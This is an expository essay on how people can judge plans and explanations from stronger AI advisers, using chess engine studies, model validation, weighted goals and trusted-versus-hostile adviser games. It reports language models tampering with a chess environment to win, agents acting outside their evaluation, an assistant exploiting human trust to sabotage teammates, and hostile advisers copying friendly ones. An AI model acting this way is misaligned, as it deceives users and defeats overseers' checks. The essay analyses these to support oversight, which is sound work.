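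For each plan, Stockfish first worked out its best move in the puzzle, the opponent's three strongest replies, its own best answer to each, and so on to the end. A language model was then asked to describe this small tree of moves briefly enough for a person to use.

The test is demanding because at each turn the player must answer up to three different replies from the opponent, not just the expected one. Stockfish scores the resulting positions, and the test continues from the one that is worst for the player. Cui and colleagues use noughts and crosses to show why testing several replies matters. A player can follow simple rules that always draw when the opponent starts in the centre but lose when the opponent starts in a corner, so someone who watched only games with a centre start would think the rules were sound.

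Thirty university students took the test on thirty puzzles from a children's book, *Chess Tactics for Kids*. Each student solved ten puzzles with no help, ten with the book's solution, and ten with a plan written by o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers rotated the three conditions among the students so that every puzzle appeared in all three, a control that the grandmasters' study lacked. The o3 model also took the test as a player. "Main line" in the table means that the opponent made only the reply Stockfish ranked first.

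| Help given | Students, main line | Students, three replies | o3, main line | o3, three replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 | 0.480 | 0.387 |
| Book solution | 0.573 | 0.531 | 0.646 | 0.588 |
| Plan written by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 | 0.722 | 0.619 |
| Best possible | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of text helped. On average, students without help ended up slightly worse than level, and students with either text ended up slightly better. But against three replies, even the better text closed only about a third of the gap between unaided and perfect play.

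On the main line, the model's plans looked better than the book's, and o3 played perfectly with them. Once the opponent could vary its replies, the students did slightly better with the book. The difference of 0.018 is small compared with the spread of about 0.12 around each average, so it does not show that human authors write better plans. The drop from 0.604 to 0.513 is more informative. The students understood the plan well enough to follow it while the game went as expected, but a researcher who tested only the main line would have overestimated how much of the strategy the plan had conveyed.

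The true drop may be larger. The students had to enter their moves in advance for every position in a prepared tree, so when a student made a mistake, the researchers had no further moves from that student to play out. They scored the position at that point, before the opponent could take further advantage of the mistake.

In a separate test with language models as the players, Cui and colleagues tried plans made only from the names of chess ideas, such as "fork" or "king safety", which commentators usually offer as reasons. Unaided, o3 scored 0.622 on these puzzles. With a list of ideas that applied to the puzzle, it scored 0.611. When a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, expanded the list into a fluent description, o3's score fell to 0.519, and after three rounds of self-criticism by the weaker model it fell to 0.421. The ideas were accurate, but the weaker model had to guess which moves they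 called for and often guessed wrong. With the full tree of moves, o3 scored 0.851.

Cui and colleagues call a plan faithful if a player can recover the engine's moves from it, whereas a faithful explanation usually means one that states what actually produced the choice. Their test cannot detect the difference because it scores only the moves, not the reasons given for them. For example, one of o3's plans has Black start by capturing a troublesome knight with the king. The move is right, but the captured piece is a rook. A player who followed the plan would get full marks for that move even though its stated purpose was false. Such errors sometimes do harm, because a player who notices one may start to doubt the rest of the plan. One student did complain about them.

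### Ideas that hold on other boards

A written plan can be excellent for one puzzle but teach nothing that applies to the next. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested whether the central idea of a contrastive explanation still held as the game went on.

The test used 100 positions from games between masters. In each, the best move kept a modest advantage and the alternative lost it. The test excluded forced mates, where the sequence of moves is itself the explanation, and positions too one-sided to need one. Stockfish 18 played on from each position after both moves, first along a single line until the position was quiet and then along several branches. For each position, this gave twelve boards on which the advantage had survived and twelve that followed the alternative.

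Researchers showed a language model four good boards and four bad ones and asked it to name a motif, meaning an idea present on the good boards and absent from the bad ones. The model wrote the motif as a short program that returns true or false for any board, and the researchers ran the program on boards the model had not seen.

This alone would be too easy to pass. In one example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good boards from the bad ones perfectly. The best move happened to lead to positions with that pawn and the alternative didn't, but the pawn had little to do with why one side stood better. So Press and Golubev added eight "nearby negatives" for each position. They made each one by following a good line almost to its end and then having the favoured side play a weaker move that threw the advantage away. The resulting board looks much like the good ones and still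 has a pawn on d6, so the motif is true of it when it should be false.

Each motif was tested on eight new good boards, eight new bad ones and the eight nearby negatives. Its score was its lowest success rate across the three sets, so a motif that was true of every nearby negative scored zero, however well it did on the other two sets.

Press and Golubev simply asked eight language models for motifs, and the models' average scores ranged from 0.031 to 0.173. Many of the motifs were of the d6 kind, such as one from Anthropic's Fable 5 that checked for a white queen on d1 and a black queen on a5.

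In the researchers' own method, BinProp, a model builds a stock of general ideas, or motifs, before it explains any moves. The researchers collected 200,000 positions, half good for the player to move and half bad. The model proposes a motif and learns how often it holds in each half. The motif "the player to move is ahead in material", for example, held in 61.5 per cent of the good positions and 5.5 per cent of the bad ones. BinProp keeps a motif if it is more common in the good positions by over one percentage point and doesn't largely duplicate one already in the stock. After a hundred rounds, it explains a move by choosing the motifs from the stock that best fit the boards shown. With this method, the same eight models scored between 0.174 and 0.296. Fable 5 had the highest score, although it had scored lowest when asked directly.

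Even the best of these scores is low. Tossing a coin for every board would average about 0.35. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a coin gives varied answers on similar boards, while a real motif tends to give the same answer on all of them and scores zero when it is wrong. Still, a score of 0.296 does not mean that 30 per cent of moves were explained. Part of the trouble is choosing among motifs. If someone who knew the answers had picked the best motif from any of the eight models for each position, the average would have been 0.660.

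Press and Golubev state that their score reflects how well ideas separate good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". BinProp does not use Stockfish's internal calculations. Having two bishops against a bishop and a knight may accompany good evaluations in thousands of positions, yet have played no part in the search that produced a particular move. To test whether an explanation was faithful, a researcher would have to interfere with the engine, for example by removing the supposed reason from its calculation and checking whether it still chose the move. Press and Golubev did not attempt this, and a high score on their test would not be a substitute.

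Another limitation is that the score applies only to the little program, not to the text that a chess player eventually reads. To produce that text, a script fills in sentence templates with facts about the board, and a language model rewrites the result to read better. The script then checks what it can, such as where the pieces stand, but nobody scored the finished text on new boards.

Press and Golubev tried the written plans of Cui and colleagues on their own test, after converting each plan's claims into a program. Fable 5's plans scored 0.024, or 0.028 when it was given the same sample boards as the other methods, which was slightly worse than asking it for motifs directly. Plans of this type had helped students and models play better, which is compatible with these low scores. "Take the knight, and if the queen recaptures, give check from c7" is what a player needs in one position,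 but it contains almost nothing that could still be true or false ten moves later. A motif such as "White has more active pieces" can still be checked ten moves later but is less help in choosing a move. Nobody has yet given BinProp's explanations to players to measure whether they choose better moves, and the results with keyword lists suggest it would be unwise to assume they would.

### Where the right answers came from

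These researchers disagree about what a good explanation should do, but all of them could grade explanations because correct answers were easy to get. Nunn could look up any position in the table. Schut and colleagues had AlphaZero's move for every puzzle. Cui and colleagues ran Stockfish on an ordinary desktop processor. Press and Golubev needed Stockfish's evaluations of 200,000 positions to build their stocks of motifs and of another 3,200 for the test, which is more than any panel of grandmasters could have supplied.

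Apart from the tablebase, the answer keys can be wrong. Stockfish may evaluate a fortress as winning, and a test that relies on it would then reward an explanation of an advantage that doesn't exist. Press and Golubev repeated their experiment on Go with KataGo as the answer key, and BinProp again improved the scores of all eight models, to between 0.149 and 0.314. But KataGo misjudged rings of stones with great confidence, and in such positions a motif that agreed with it would score well and mislead the reader. These positions are rare in games between experts, so they probably have little effect on the averages, but anyone who wants an explanation because a position looks strange is more likely to encounter one.

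Press and Golubev could not use an engine to test whether an explanation is useful to a person who reads it, so they asked fifteen titled players, most of them FIDE Masters, a rank two steps below grandmaster. Each player saw two positions and two explanations from the same language model, one produced with BinProp and one without, and chose the one that better explained why a side stood better. Over 232 choices, the players preferred the BinProp explanation 59.9 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, which includes 50 per cent, so they may have had no real preference.

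When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they made the same choice 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. On questions where at least three quarters of the players agreed, they chose the explanation with the higher score 68.4 per cent of the time, with an interval just above 50 per cent. The scores therefore seem loosely connected to what experienced players find convincing. Nobody asked the players to make a move, so there is no way to tell which of them had been convinced by the right explanation.

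## What changes when the rules are not fixed or fully known?

The tablebases and engines that supplied the right answers in chess relied on the rules of the game. The councillor with the traffic scheme has no complete set of rules, and what she can still check depends on which parts are missing.

### What the Laws of Chess settle

The Laws of Chess, published by the international chess federation (FIDE, 2022), have two parts. The first, which covers the game on the board, sets out how each piece moves and defines a legal move as one that meets those requirements. Nothing outside the board affects where a piece can move, so a player who worries that the engine has an option she hasn't thought of can check every possibility. The Laws also fix what each move does. A captured piece comes off the board, and a pawn that reaches the far side immediately becomes a new piece.

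In chess, small errors in placing the pieces do not accumulate, so the position is as definite after forty moves as after one. A knight that stands crooked on its square is still on that square, and the player whose turn it is may straighten it if she first announces that she will.

Even chess has a complete rulebook only for the pieces. The second part of FIDE's Laws covers the people playing. Article 11 forbids players to take outside advice or to annoy the opponent "in any manner whatsoever", which includes making unreasonable offers of a draw. The arbiter, the official in charge, may demand to inspect a player's clothes and bags. According to the preface, the Laws cannot cover every situation, and the rest is left to the arbiter's judgement.

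Outside board games, a plan may involve actions that nobody thought to list, or it may depend on a mechanism the reviewer doesn't know. Even if she knows all the actions and mechanisms, a small early error in a forecast may grow until the forecast is worthless.

### Actions nobody listed

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls an agent uncontainable if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds or predict precisely what it can and cannot do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board, because if she could predict its every move, she could play as well as it does. In the wider world, she can easily predict the program, because she knows it won't knock over the board.

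An agent that searches among strategies people handle badly can be uncontainable without being cleverer than the people it surprises. For example, the Go program that beat KataGo with rings of stones lost to amateurs.

Yudkowsky calls a setting that makes this likely a "rich domain". A domain is rich relative to our intelligence if it meets two conditions. First, it has too many strategies, of too many irregular kinds, for us to find all the best ones. Second, what we know about how it works does not easily let us rule out a particular event or show that a particular goal is out of reach.

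Chess satisfies the first clause for any human player but often fails the second. A novice who has only her king left against Stockfish's king and bishop knows she won't lose, because a king and bishop cannot checkmate a lone king. She can know this without imagining any of Stockfish's moves. The councillor can seldom prove anything so absolute. She may be sure that no driver would use the lane behind the cemetery as a short cut, but she is guessing how drivers will behave.

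He shows how much the rules of a game leave out by listing what a player could do to win a chess game in the real world. The player could choose moves especially likely to fool this opponent, annoy her, offer to let her win future games, drug her, shoot her, switch the pieces while she isn't looking, bribe the referee, or sabotage the cameras so that she appears to have cheated. The player could even turn a badly designed circuit into a radio to reach the Internet. An evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a clock circuit once produced a radio instead. He ranks real-world noughts and crosses as a richer domain than Go considered purely as a set of rules.

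Anyone could think of most of these actions, and FIDE has rules against several. But a reviewer can never finish checking the list, because it has no natural end. Yudkowsky is cautious about how often this matters, claiming only that we should put the probability that a superintelligence is uncontainable at one third or more if its options are more complicated than proving theorems. That is enough to justify precautions, but far from enough to show that every real task is rich.

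*Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that some language models told to win at chess altered the game environment in tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test acted outside their evaluation (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Stockfish on its own does not pose this problem, because it searches only legal moves. A reviewer therefore needs to know what a system can act on, as well as how well it plays.

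### A design that a reviewer can read but not judge

Suppose the plan does list every action, in full. The reviewer may still be unable to work out what those actions will do.

Yudkowsky gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. She would see the point of bringing water from the river and running it over nearby surfaces. If somebody showed her a sketch of an air conditioner, without demonstrating the machine or explaining how it works, she wouldn't recognise it as a way of cooling anything.

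An air conditioner pumps a fluid round a loop. The compressor squeezes the vapour and makes it hot, and the vapour gives off this heat outdoors and turns to liquid. On the way back indoors the pressure drops, so the liquid evaporates and takes heat from the room. Even if the sketch showed every pipe correctly, no amount of studying it would teach her how pressure and temperature are related or that electricity can drive a motor.

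She would be equally unable to spot a harmful design. If the fluid circulates the other way, much the same machine takes heat from outdoors and warms the house, and the two drawings might differ only in the setting of one valve.

Chess players don't face this difficulty because they already know every rule. A grandmaster could easily have missed the idea when AlphaZero put its bishop on g5 and then retreated it, but with enough calculation he could have found it himself.

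An adviser can narrow the gap by teaching the missing fact. He could give her a cylinder with a tight piston and let her feel the air warm as she compresses it and cool as it expands. She would then have checked one step of the explanation herself, but she would still have to take his word that all the steps work together at the size of a house, unless he could run the machine for an hour. Teaching also takes time, which matters if the plan depends on forty unfamiliar facts instead of two.

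### Twelve bounces

A reviewer can know every rule and still be unable to trust a long forecast. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, shows this with a simplified game of pinball in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks arranged in a triangle. The ball's path follows from school geometry.

Suppose the ball is heading for a disk of radius R, along a line that passes the disk's centre at a distance b. It strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. If its path is off by a small amount db, then θ is off by db/(R cos θ), which is at least db/R. The ball leaves the disk at the angle at which it arrived, so its new direction is off by twice the error in θ. The next disk is at least a distance L away, so by the time the ball reaches it, its path is off by at least (2L/R) × db.

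With disks 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. The table starts from an error the width of an atom and multiplies it by exactly five at each bounce.

| Bounces | Error in the ball's path |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 11 | 5 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After twelve bounces, the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so the real ball may miss a disk that the forecast has it hitting in the middle.

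Greater precision helps surprisingly little. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the ball's position becomes unpredictable after four bounces. Making the launcher a million times more accurate, down to the width of an atom, adds only eight more. AI Impacts uses the example to argue that chaos limits how well any planner can perform, however intelligent. The more immediate lesson for a reviewer is that a detailed forecast can be inaccurate. An adviser's computer can print the ball's position to six decimal places for each of thirty bounces, but nothing in the printout will show that the thirtieth position is less reliable than the third.

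A long engine line can fail because the opponent doesn't play the expected replies, but if both sides play the moves in the line, they will reach exactly the position the engine showed. Pinball has no opponent, so when a plan fails there, the cause must be something else.

Not all long plans are like this. Many systems shrink errors, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm. Skilled pinball players also do much better than the calculation might suggest. According to AI Impacts, they catch the ball with the flippers and then aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. They aim again after each catch, so errors have little chance to build up.

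The councillor can ask for something similar. If the adviser forecasts ten years of traffic from a single starting point, she should ask which quantities are sensitive to small errors in the first year. If the plan is to count cars every three months and adjust the bus lanes, she needs to trust the forecast for only about three months at a time, provided the city can still change the lanes after each count.

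### When a simulator can stand in for the rules

An adviser who lacks a rulebook may offer a simulation instead. Running one can look much like playing out a chess move. A councillor enters a road closure, the program moves thousands of simulated cars, and a map shows the result.

The rules of chess determine what follows a move, but what a simulated car does after crossing a bridge depends on what the modellers believed about drivers. The simulated result follows from those beliefs, and it is evidence about the city only to the extent that someone has compared the model with the city and found that they agree.

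Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can show such a model to be true. These models are programs that predict, for example, how radioactive waste will move through rock. One can prove a result in a closed system such as mathematics, where the meaning of every symbol is settled in advance, but a model of real rock relies on measurements that are always incomplete and assumptions that may not hold at the next site.

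A model that agrees with past observations can still be wrong. Several different models can produce the same output, and two mistakes in one model may cancel each other out. Modellers also adjust their models until they fit, so the fit is partly their own work. Oreskes and her co-authors point out that an input error may be too small to show over the years on record, yet cause large deviations over a much longer period. Conditions may also change. In pinball one can at least calculate how fast the error grows, but Oreskes notes in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science* that models of complex natural systems carry uncertainties that nobody can fully specify.

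This standard is too strict for deciding when to use a model because, as the 1994 paper accepts, it would mean that no scientific hypothesis is ever verified. The paper also allows that a model is more likely to be sound if its successes are numerous and varied. To judge a model this way, a reviewer needs a record of forecasts on questions like hers that were made before the event and then compared with what happened.

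Short-range weather forecasting has such a record. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, compares its forecasts with observations at around 120 sites. In spring 2026, its forecast of the day's highest temperature was within 2°C of the observed figure 95 per cent of the time at one day ahead and 77 per cent at five days. The previous winter's figures were 96 and 74 per cent. These are the Met Office's own figures, and someone who always guessed the seasonal average would also be right on some days. Still, a builder deciding whether to pour concrete tomorrow can rely on the forecast without understanding the equations, and can see from the record that she should rely on it less for next week.

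The useful range of weather forecasts can also grow. According to the Met Office's *How accurate are our public forecasts?*, a four-day forecast is now as accurate as a one-day forecast was thirty years ago. Forecasts for whole seasons remain much weaker. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts describe the skill of the centre's seasonal forecasts that year as modest. Its seasonal forecast missed an unusually cold winter in North America.

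Researchers have long put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge this using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. For dates in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions to improve the forecasts. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond thirty days. It remains unclear whether anyone could find such starting conditions before the weather has happened.

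They also fed the adjusted conditions into a different model, Pangu-Weather, where the error fell by at most 21 per cent and the benefit peaked at four days. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments corrected errors in GraphCast itself as well as errors in the record of the weather, so some of the improvement came from inputs that suited GraphCast in particular. A planning system that tries thousands of plans in a simulator and presents the winner could have the same problem, because the search will favour plans that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. Running the winning plan through a second simulator is a sensible check, but a much weaker one if both simulators rest on the same assumptions.

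The weather record is also a limited guide to reviewing plans because a plan is meant to change the conditions being predicted. Tomorrow's temperature doesn't depend on the forecast, so each day is a fair test of it, but a city closes a bridge in order to change the traffic. A traffic model that has predicted ordinary Tuesdays correctly for years may never have been tested on a Tuesday with the bridge closed, which is the situation the councillor has to judge. If other cities have closed bridges and compared the results with a forecast from the same model, she should ask for those cases first.

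### Allowing only familiar actions

One could fairly reply that most real plans, unlike the air conditioner, use familiar actions. A hospital that wants shorter queues will change its rotas and appointment times, and a shop that wants less waste will order different quantities of the same goods. The reviewer can require this by drawing up a list of permitted actions and letting the AI choose only from that list.

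Chess organisers already do something like this to keep players from getting outside help. FIDE forbids any electronic device at the venue that the arbiter has not specifically approved, instead of trying to list every device that could help a player cheat. The arbiter can then turn away a device without knowing what it does.

How well this works for plans depends on how the list is enforced. If the AI can only send settings to a traffic-light controller, and the controller rejects any green phase outside 20 to 90 seconds, the list limits what the AI can do. (If the plan is a computer program, formal proof and software tests can sometimes set such limits too.) But if the AI has general access to the city's computers and is simply told to change only the lights, the list only describes what the city hopes will happen.

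The entries also have to be specific. "Bishop to g5" describes exactly one move, but "write to residents" covers every possible letter, including misleading ones, so a reviewer who approves it as a familiar action has not checked what the letter will say. She can set the wording in advance, but each such restriction gives her more work and leaves the AI less room to find something better.

Familiar actions can also have unfamiliar effects when combined. Doctors know aspirin and the blood thinner warfarin well, and each is often safe by itself, but together they can cause serious bleeding. Ten permitted actions make 45 pairs to consider, and a hundred make 4,950, not counting larger groups. A short list therefore leaves the reviewer fewer possible mechanisms to check, besides helping with unlisted actions. A long list can be nearly as hard to judge as no list, even if each item is harmless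 by itself.

It does almost nothing about errors that grow. The pinball player has few actions to choose from and the rules are fully known, yet the forecast still fails by the twelfth bounce. To deal with that, the reviewer has to limit how far ahead the plan commits her. If the city can recover from a bad month, she can approve the traffic-light settings for one month and check the counts before approving the next month's.

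A short list of familiar actions, strictly enforced and approved for short periods, restores much of what the rules of chess provide. It also rules out the best ideas a more capable adviser might have. An eleventh-century householder who allowed only actions she already understood would get an excellent plan for cooling her house with river water, but not an air conditioner. For that, she would have to add compressing a gas to her list, and she would want to experiment with a piston first.

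## What changes when the goal is disputed or the adviser may not share it?

Suppose the councillor restricts her adviser to familiar actions and finds a traffic model with a good record. She can more or less trust the forecasts, but she may still disagree with him about which forecast describes the better city.

Chess players rarely disagree about the goal. If two friends argue about whether White should castle or take a pawn, and Stockfish gives castling +0.9 and the capture +0.3, they stop arguing or start discussing why castling is better. The scores settle the argument because both friends want to know which move gives White the better chance of winning. If one of them instead wanted a position for teaching her pupils about rook endings, the scores would give her no reason to change her mind.

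Engines do trade one thing for another, as a player does when giving up a pawn to attack the king. Deep Blue's 8,000 weights were in effect exchange rates for such trades. But a chess program that overvalues attacks loses games, so its developers can lower the weight until it loses fewer. The councillor has no similar test for how many minutes of bus passengers' time a shopkeeper's lost trade is worth.

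### Two plans and four sets of weights

Suppose the adviser scores both traffic schemes from 0 to 10 on cost, safety and fairness, with 10 the best. (I have made up the scores.)

| Plan | Cost | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close two bridges | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Charge drivers | 9 | 7 | 3 |

He then gives each count a weight, multiplies each score by its weight, and adds up the results. With 40 per cent on cost, 20 on safety and 40 on fairness, the closure gets 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.0. The charge gets 6.2, so he recommends it, though other weights would give different totals.

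| Weights for cost, safety and fairness | Close two bridges | Charge drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 20, 30 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 40, 20, 40 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 35, 20, 45 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| 30, 20, 50 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

Moving five percentage points of weight from cost to fairness reverses the recommendation. With safety fixed at 20 per cent, the two plans tie when fairness is weighted at 42 per cent and cost at 38 per cent.

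The adviser might explain his choice by saying that the charge costs less and is slightly safer. The councillor can confirm both claims. But they are also true in the rows where the closure wins, so they can't be the whole reason for preferring the charge.

The scales can also hide a trade-off. Suppose each point on the cost scale stands for £1 million a year, so the charge's five-point lead is worth £5 million a year. If the adviser had used £2 million a point, the same £5 million would have given a lead of 2.5 points, and the closure would have scored 6.5 on cost. With the weights unchanged (40, 20 and 40), the closure would then have won by 7.0 to 6.2. Somebody also defined "fairness" as fairness to people who live far from a bus route, and a shopkeeper near the bridges might have defined it differently.

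The weights given to each count don't matter if one plan is at least as good as the other on all of them. The adviser then only has to defend his scores, much as an engine's user only has to check the lines. Asking for such a plan first is worthwhile, though the easy ones have probably been adopted already.

Otherwise, an explanation of a real plan, unlike one of a chess move, has to include which aims the adviser traded against each other, and at what rate. He could say that he recommends the charge because it saves £5 million a year, that it puts the burden on people without a bus, and that anyone who gives fairness a weight of more than 42 per cent should prefer to close the bridges. The councillor would then know what she was agreeing to, but not whether she was entitled to choose the weights for everyone else. Rittel and Webber called such problems wicked because of that question of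 entitlement.

### The best move for whom?

Even in chess, knowing that White wants to win doesn't settle which drawn position White should prefer. Under perfect play, every position is a win, a draw or a loss. Yet some drawn positions are so simple that no grandmaster would lose them, while others require one side to find a series of exact moves. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, point out that the rules alone don't explain this difference, which depends on what people find hard. A program that knew the theoretical value of every position, but nothing about people, could miss chances to give a human opponent difficult positions.

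The same is true of the player's own side. Suppose one move wins by force, but she must then find five difficult moves in a row and loses if she misses any. Another move keeps a simple advantage, which she converts into a win 70 per cent of the time. An engine playing the game itself should choose the first move. If she finds each difficult move 80 per cent of the time, she will find all five only 33 per cent of the time, so she should choose the second. But if the engine will help her with four of the five, her chance of winning rises to 80 per cent and the first move becomes best for her too.

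*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations and in an experiment with chess players. When help was rare, advice that accounted for how the player would continue worked better than advice based on perfect play, particularly for low- and intermediate-skill players. The advantage shrank as help became more frequent. The experiment assumed that players follow every recommendation, which they don't always do. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) also concludes that engine scores often have limited practical value for people, because a player has to find a precise sequence of good moves to get the result the score indicates.

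Two honest advisers can therefore recommend different moves to the same player even though both want her to win. The councillor should likewise ask who the forecast assumes will run the scheme. A scheme that requires retiming forty junctions every week may work in a city with a large traffic department but fail in hers.

This also makes a dishonest adviser harder to catch. An adviser who recommends the engine's third-ranked move may be sparing the player a position she can't handle, or leading her into a lost one.

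### A friendly adviser and a hostile one

Miller and colleagues wanted to prepare for an "oracle", a powerful AI that can affect the world only by exchanging messages with people. Its users would still have to decide whether to act on its messages. The researchers suggested practising with chess, where superhuman programs already exist.

In their proposal, a player receives one adviser at the start of a game, either a friendly one who wants her to win or a hostile one who wants her to lose. Both types are far stronger than the player or the opponent. The player knows the probability of each type but not which type she has. The probability of a hostile adviser is high enough that she would do better to ignore all the advice than to follow all of it. Before each move, the adviser sends a message, which may be a single move, several moves, or moves with reasons.

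All four participants would start as AI systems, because learning their roles would take millions of games. The opponent would train separately and have no information about the advisers. Without advice, the player and the opponent should be equally strong, so that any difference in results comes from the advice. To test whether the player uses the advice, the researchers could make it choose a move before receiving any, then let it keep that move or switch to one the adviser proposed. People could take over the player's role later.

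The main aim was to find how low the chance of a friendly adviser must fall before a player ignores all advice. If a sensible player ignored any adviser with less than a 40 per cent chance of being friendly, that would be worse news for users of a future oracle than a threshold of 20 per cent.

Sometimes a player should follow an adviser she distrusts. Suppose a prize lies behind one of ten doors and her adviser has a 20 per cent chance of being friendly. Following his advice gives her a 20 per cent chance of the prize, against 10 per cent if she guesses. A chess player in a hopeless position also has little to lose by following advice. We learn nothing from such cases about how to judge advice, so the paper proposes excluding them or using games in which the player can always do worse.

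### Why a hostile adviser can copy a friendly one

A friendly adviser cannot prove that he is friendly through messages alone, because a hostile adviser can send any message a friendly one can. Either can say "This sacrifice opens a file against the black king" without penalty. A hostile adviser can also give a good explanation or admit uncertainty in order to seem friendly.

Miller and colleagues use another game with doors to show when an adviser can earn trust through his actions. The player must open two of many doors, one after the other. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The adviser knows where everything is and suggests a door each time. A friendly adviser suggests the door with the great prize first. A hostile adviser could do the same, but he would be giving the player the great prize for a chance to make her miss the small one, so he has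 no reason to. If the player finds the great prize behind the first door, she can safely follow the second suggestion. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium because the two types of adviser act differently and so reveal which type they are.

The separating equilibrium disappears if one door hides a trap that goes off only when she opens that door second, and if the trap does much more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile adviser will give her the great prize if this lets him lead her into the trap, so he would copy anything a friendly adviser could do to earn her trust.

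Chess seems to fall between these two games. A hostile adviser who recommends strong moves to gain the player's trust works against himself, because those moves improve her position, perhaps so much that she can win without him. But a single mistake on move forty can lose a game that she has played well until then, in which case his earlier good advice did him little harm. His best chance is to recommend a move that looks good to a person and turns out badly only several moves later, so he needs to understand both people and chess.

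The strongest move may look absurd, and a player who expects treachery will reject it. A friendly adviser may therefore help her more by recommending a slightly weaker move whose point she can see. Miller and colleagues wanted to know whether the player would do best to follow only advice she understands.

I think understanding an adviser's plan would help a player only so far as it lets her check the plan. If a hostile adviser showed her a forced mate, she could play through it and win, which would defeat his purpose. A persuasive account of why her bishop belongs on g5 would protect her much less, because it is harder to check.

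An adviser's goal can also overlap with the player's, as the goal of a salesman on commission can overlap with a customer's. In one proposed variation, the adviser cares only that the opponent's queen gets captured at some point. Much of his advice would be sound, but he might then recommend a move that wins the queen and loses the game.

### What researchers have built

Nobody appears to have published a chess version with trained advisers, although a small project could easily have escaped notice. Related tests exist in other settings. *Learning to Lie* (2025) describes an AI assistant that learned to predict how far its human teammates would trust it and used those predictions to damage their results in a trivia game. Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, tested four language models in a signalling game, where players can send any message, true or false,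 without penalty. Controlled studies such as *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) have compared debate with advice from a single consultant.

*The Point of No Return* (2026) includes two settings that come closer to the chess proposal. In one, a guide who can see a whole maze recommends a direction to an explorer who sees only part of it. A recommendation counts as deceptive if it doesn't lie on a shortest path. In the other, an adviser recommends one investment a month. He knows the expected returns, the risks and his own commission, while the investor sees only public descriptions. She can follow his advice or audit it. If she audits it, she takes a second opinion and he earns nothing.

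The maze has a definite shortest path, so the researchers can label the guide's advice without asking anyone what the explorer should want. Someone would have to choose the weights before they could label advice about the bridges the same way.

### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023 Yudkowsky suggested a version that needed only people. A player would get advice from three experts, two of them lying, to see whether he played better than usual. Zane, a member of the internet forum LessWrong, organised two such games and described the first in *Deception Chess*. Zane barred the advisers from using engines, because they were supposed to give either their own reasoning or lies presented as their own reasoning.

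| | Game one | Game two |
|---|---|---|
| Advised player | Alex, very roughly 800–900 on the US scale | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | very roughly 1500–1600 on the US scale | roughly 1900 on the website Chess.com |
| Opponent | the program Komodo 12, perhaps 1200–1300 on the US scale | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Time used | about 2.5 hours of 3 | just over 2 hours of 3 |
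| Result | Alex won | Max lost |
| Verdict on the advisers | 70 per cent confident in a liar | identified both liars |

In game one, Zane was the honest adviser, and Adam Yedidia and a forum member called Aphyer were the liars. All three discussed the moves with Alex in an online chat. The liars began with good moves to avoid giving themselves away. On move 17, Adam recommended a pawn advance that turned out to be White's first big mistake. Zane had overlooked Black's best reply and didn't object.

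Four moves later, Zane wanted to put the queen on d5. Aphyer also thought this was the best move, so invented a worry that the queen might get trapped there and hinted that Zane was plotting to help Black. Alex chose a quieter queen move. When the players checked with an engine afterwards, they found that Black really could have trapped the queen. Aphyer's attempt to mislead Alex had saved him from what might have been a losing blunder and earned his trust.

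Aphyer planned to be "almost entirely honest" for most of the game and betray Alex near the end, much as a hostile adviser would in the game with the trap. But Komodo played badly, giving away a pawn on move 28, and Alex won before Aphyer could betray him. Aphyer thought fifteen more moves would probably have been enough to sabotage Alex. By the end, Alex thought there was a 70 per cent chance that Aphyer was the honest adviser.

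In the second game, Conor Bekaert was honest, and Blake Young and Henri Lemoine were lying. Max had trouble with chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one the advisers had suggested. On move 22, Blake told him to capture a rook in the corner with his knight. Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder. Max was short of time and took the rook. White then took his queen and checkmated him eleven moves later.

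Max said afterwards that he had been sure Blake was lying but hadn't realised there were two liars. Once he knew, he identified Henri as the second with 90 per cent confidence. Alex won despite trusting a liar. Max lost after following Blake's advice, though he may have become sure that Blake was lying only when he lost his queen.

These two informal games prove little, and Zane never organised a third. If the estimated ratings are right, Alex would have scored about 9 per cent on average against Komodo without advice, so his win is weak evidence that the advice helped. But the ratings were guesses, nobody measured how he did against Komodo on his own, and Komodo made several mistakes that helped him. The second game changed the player, the advisers, the opponent and the skill gap at once.

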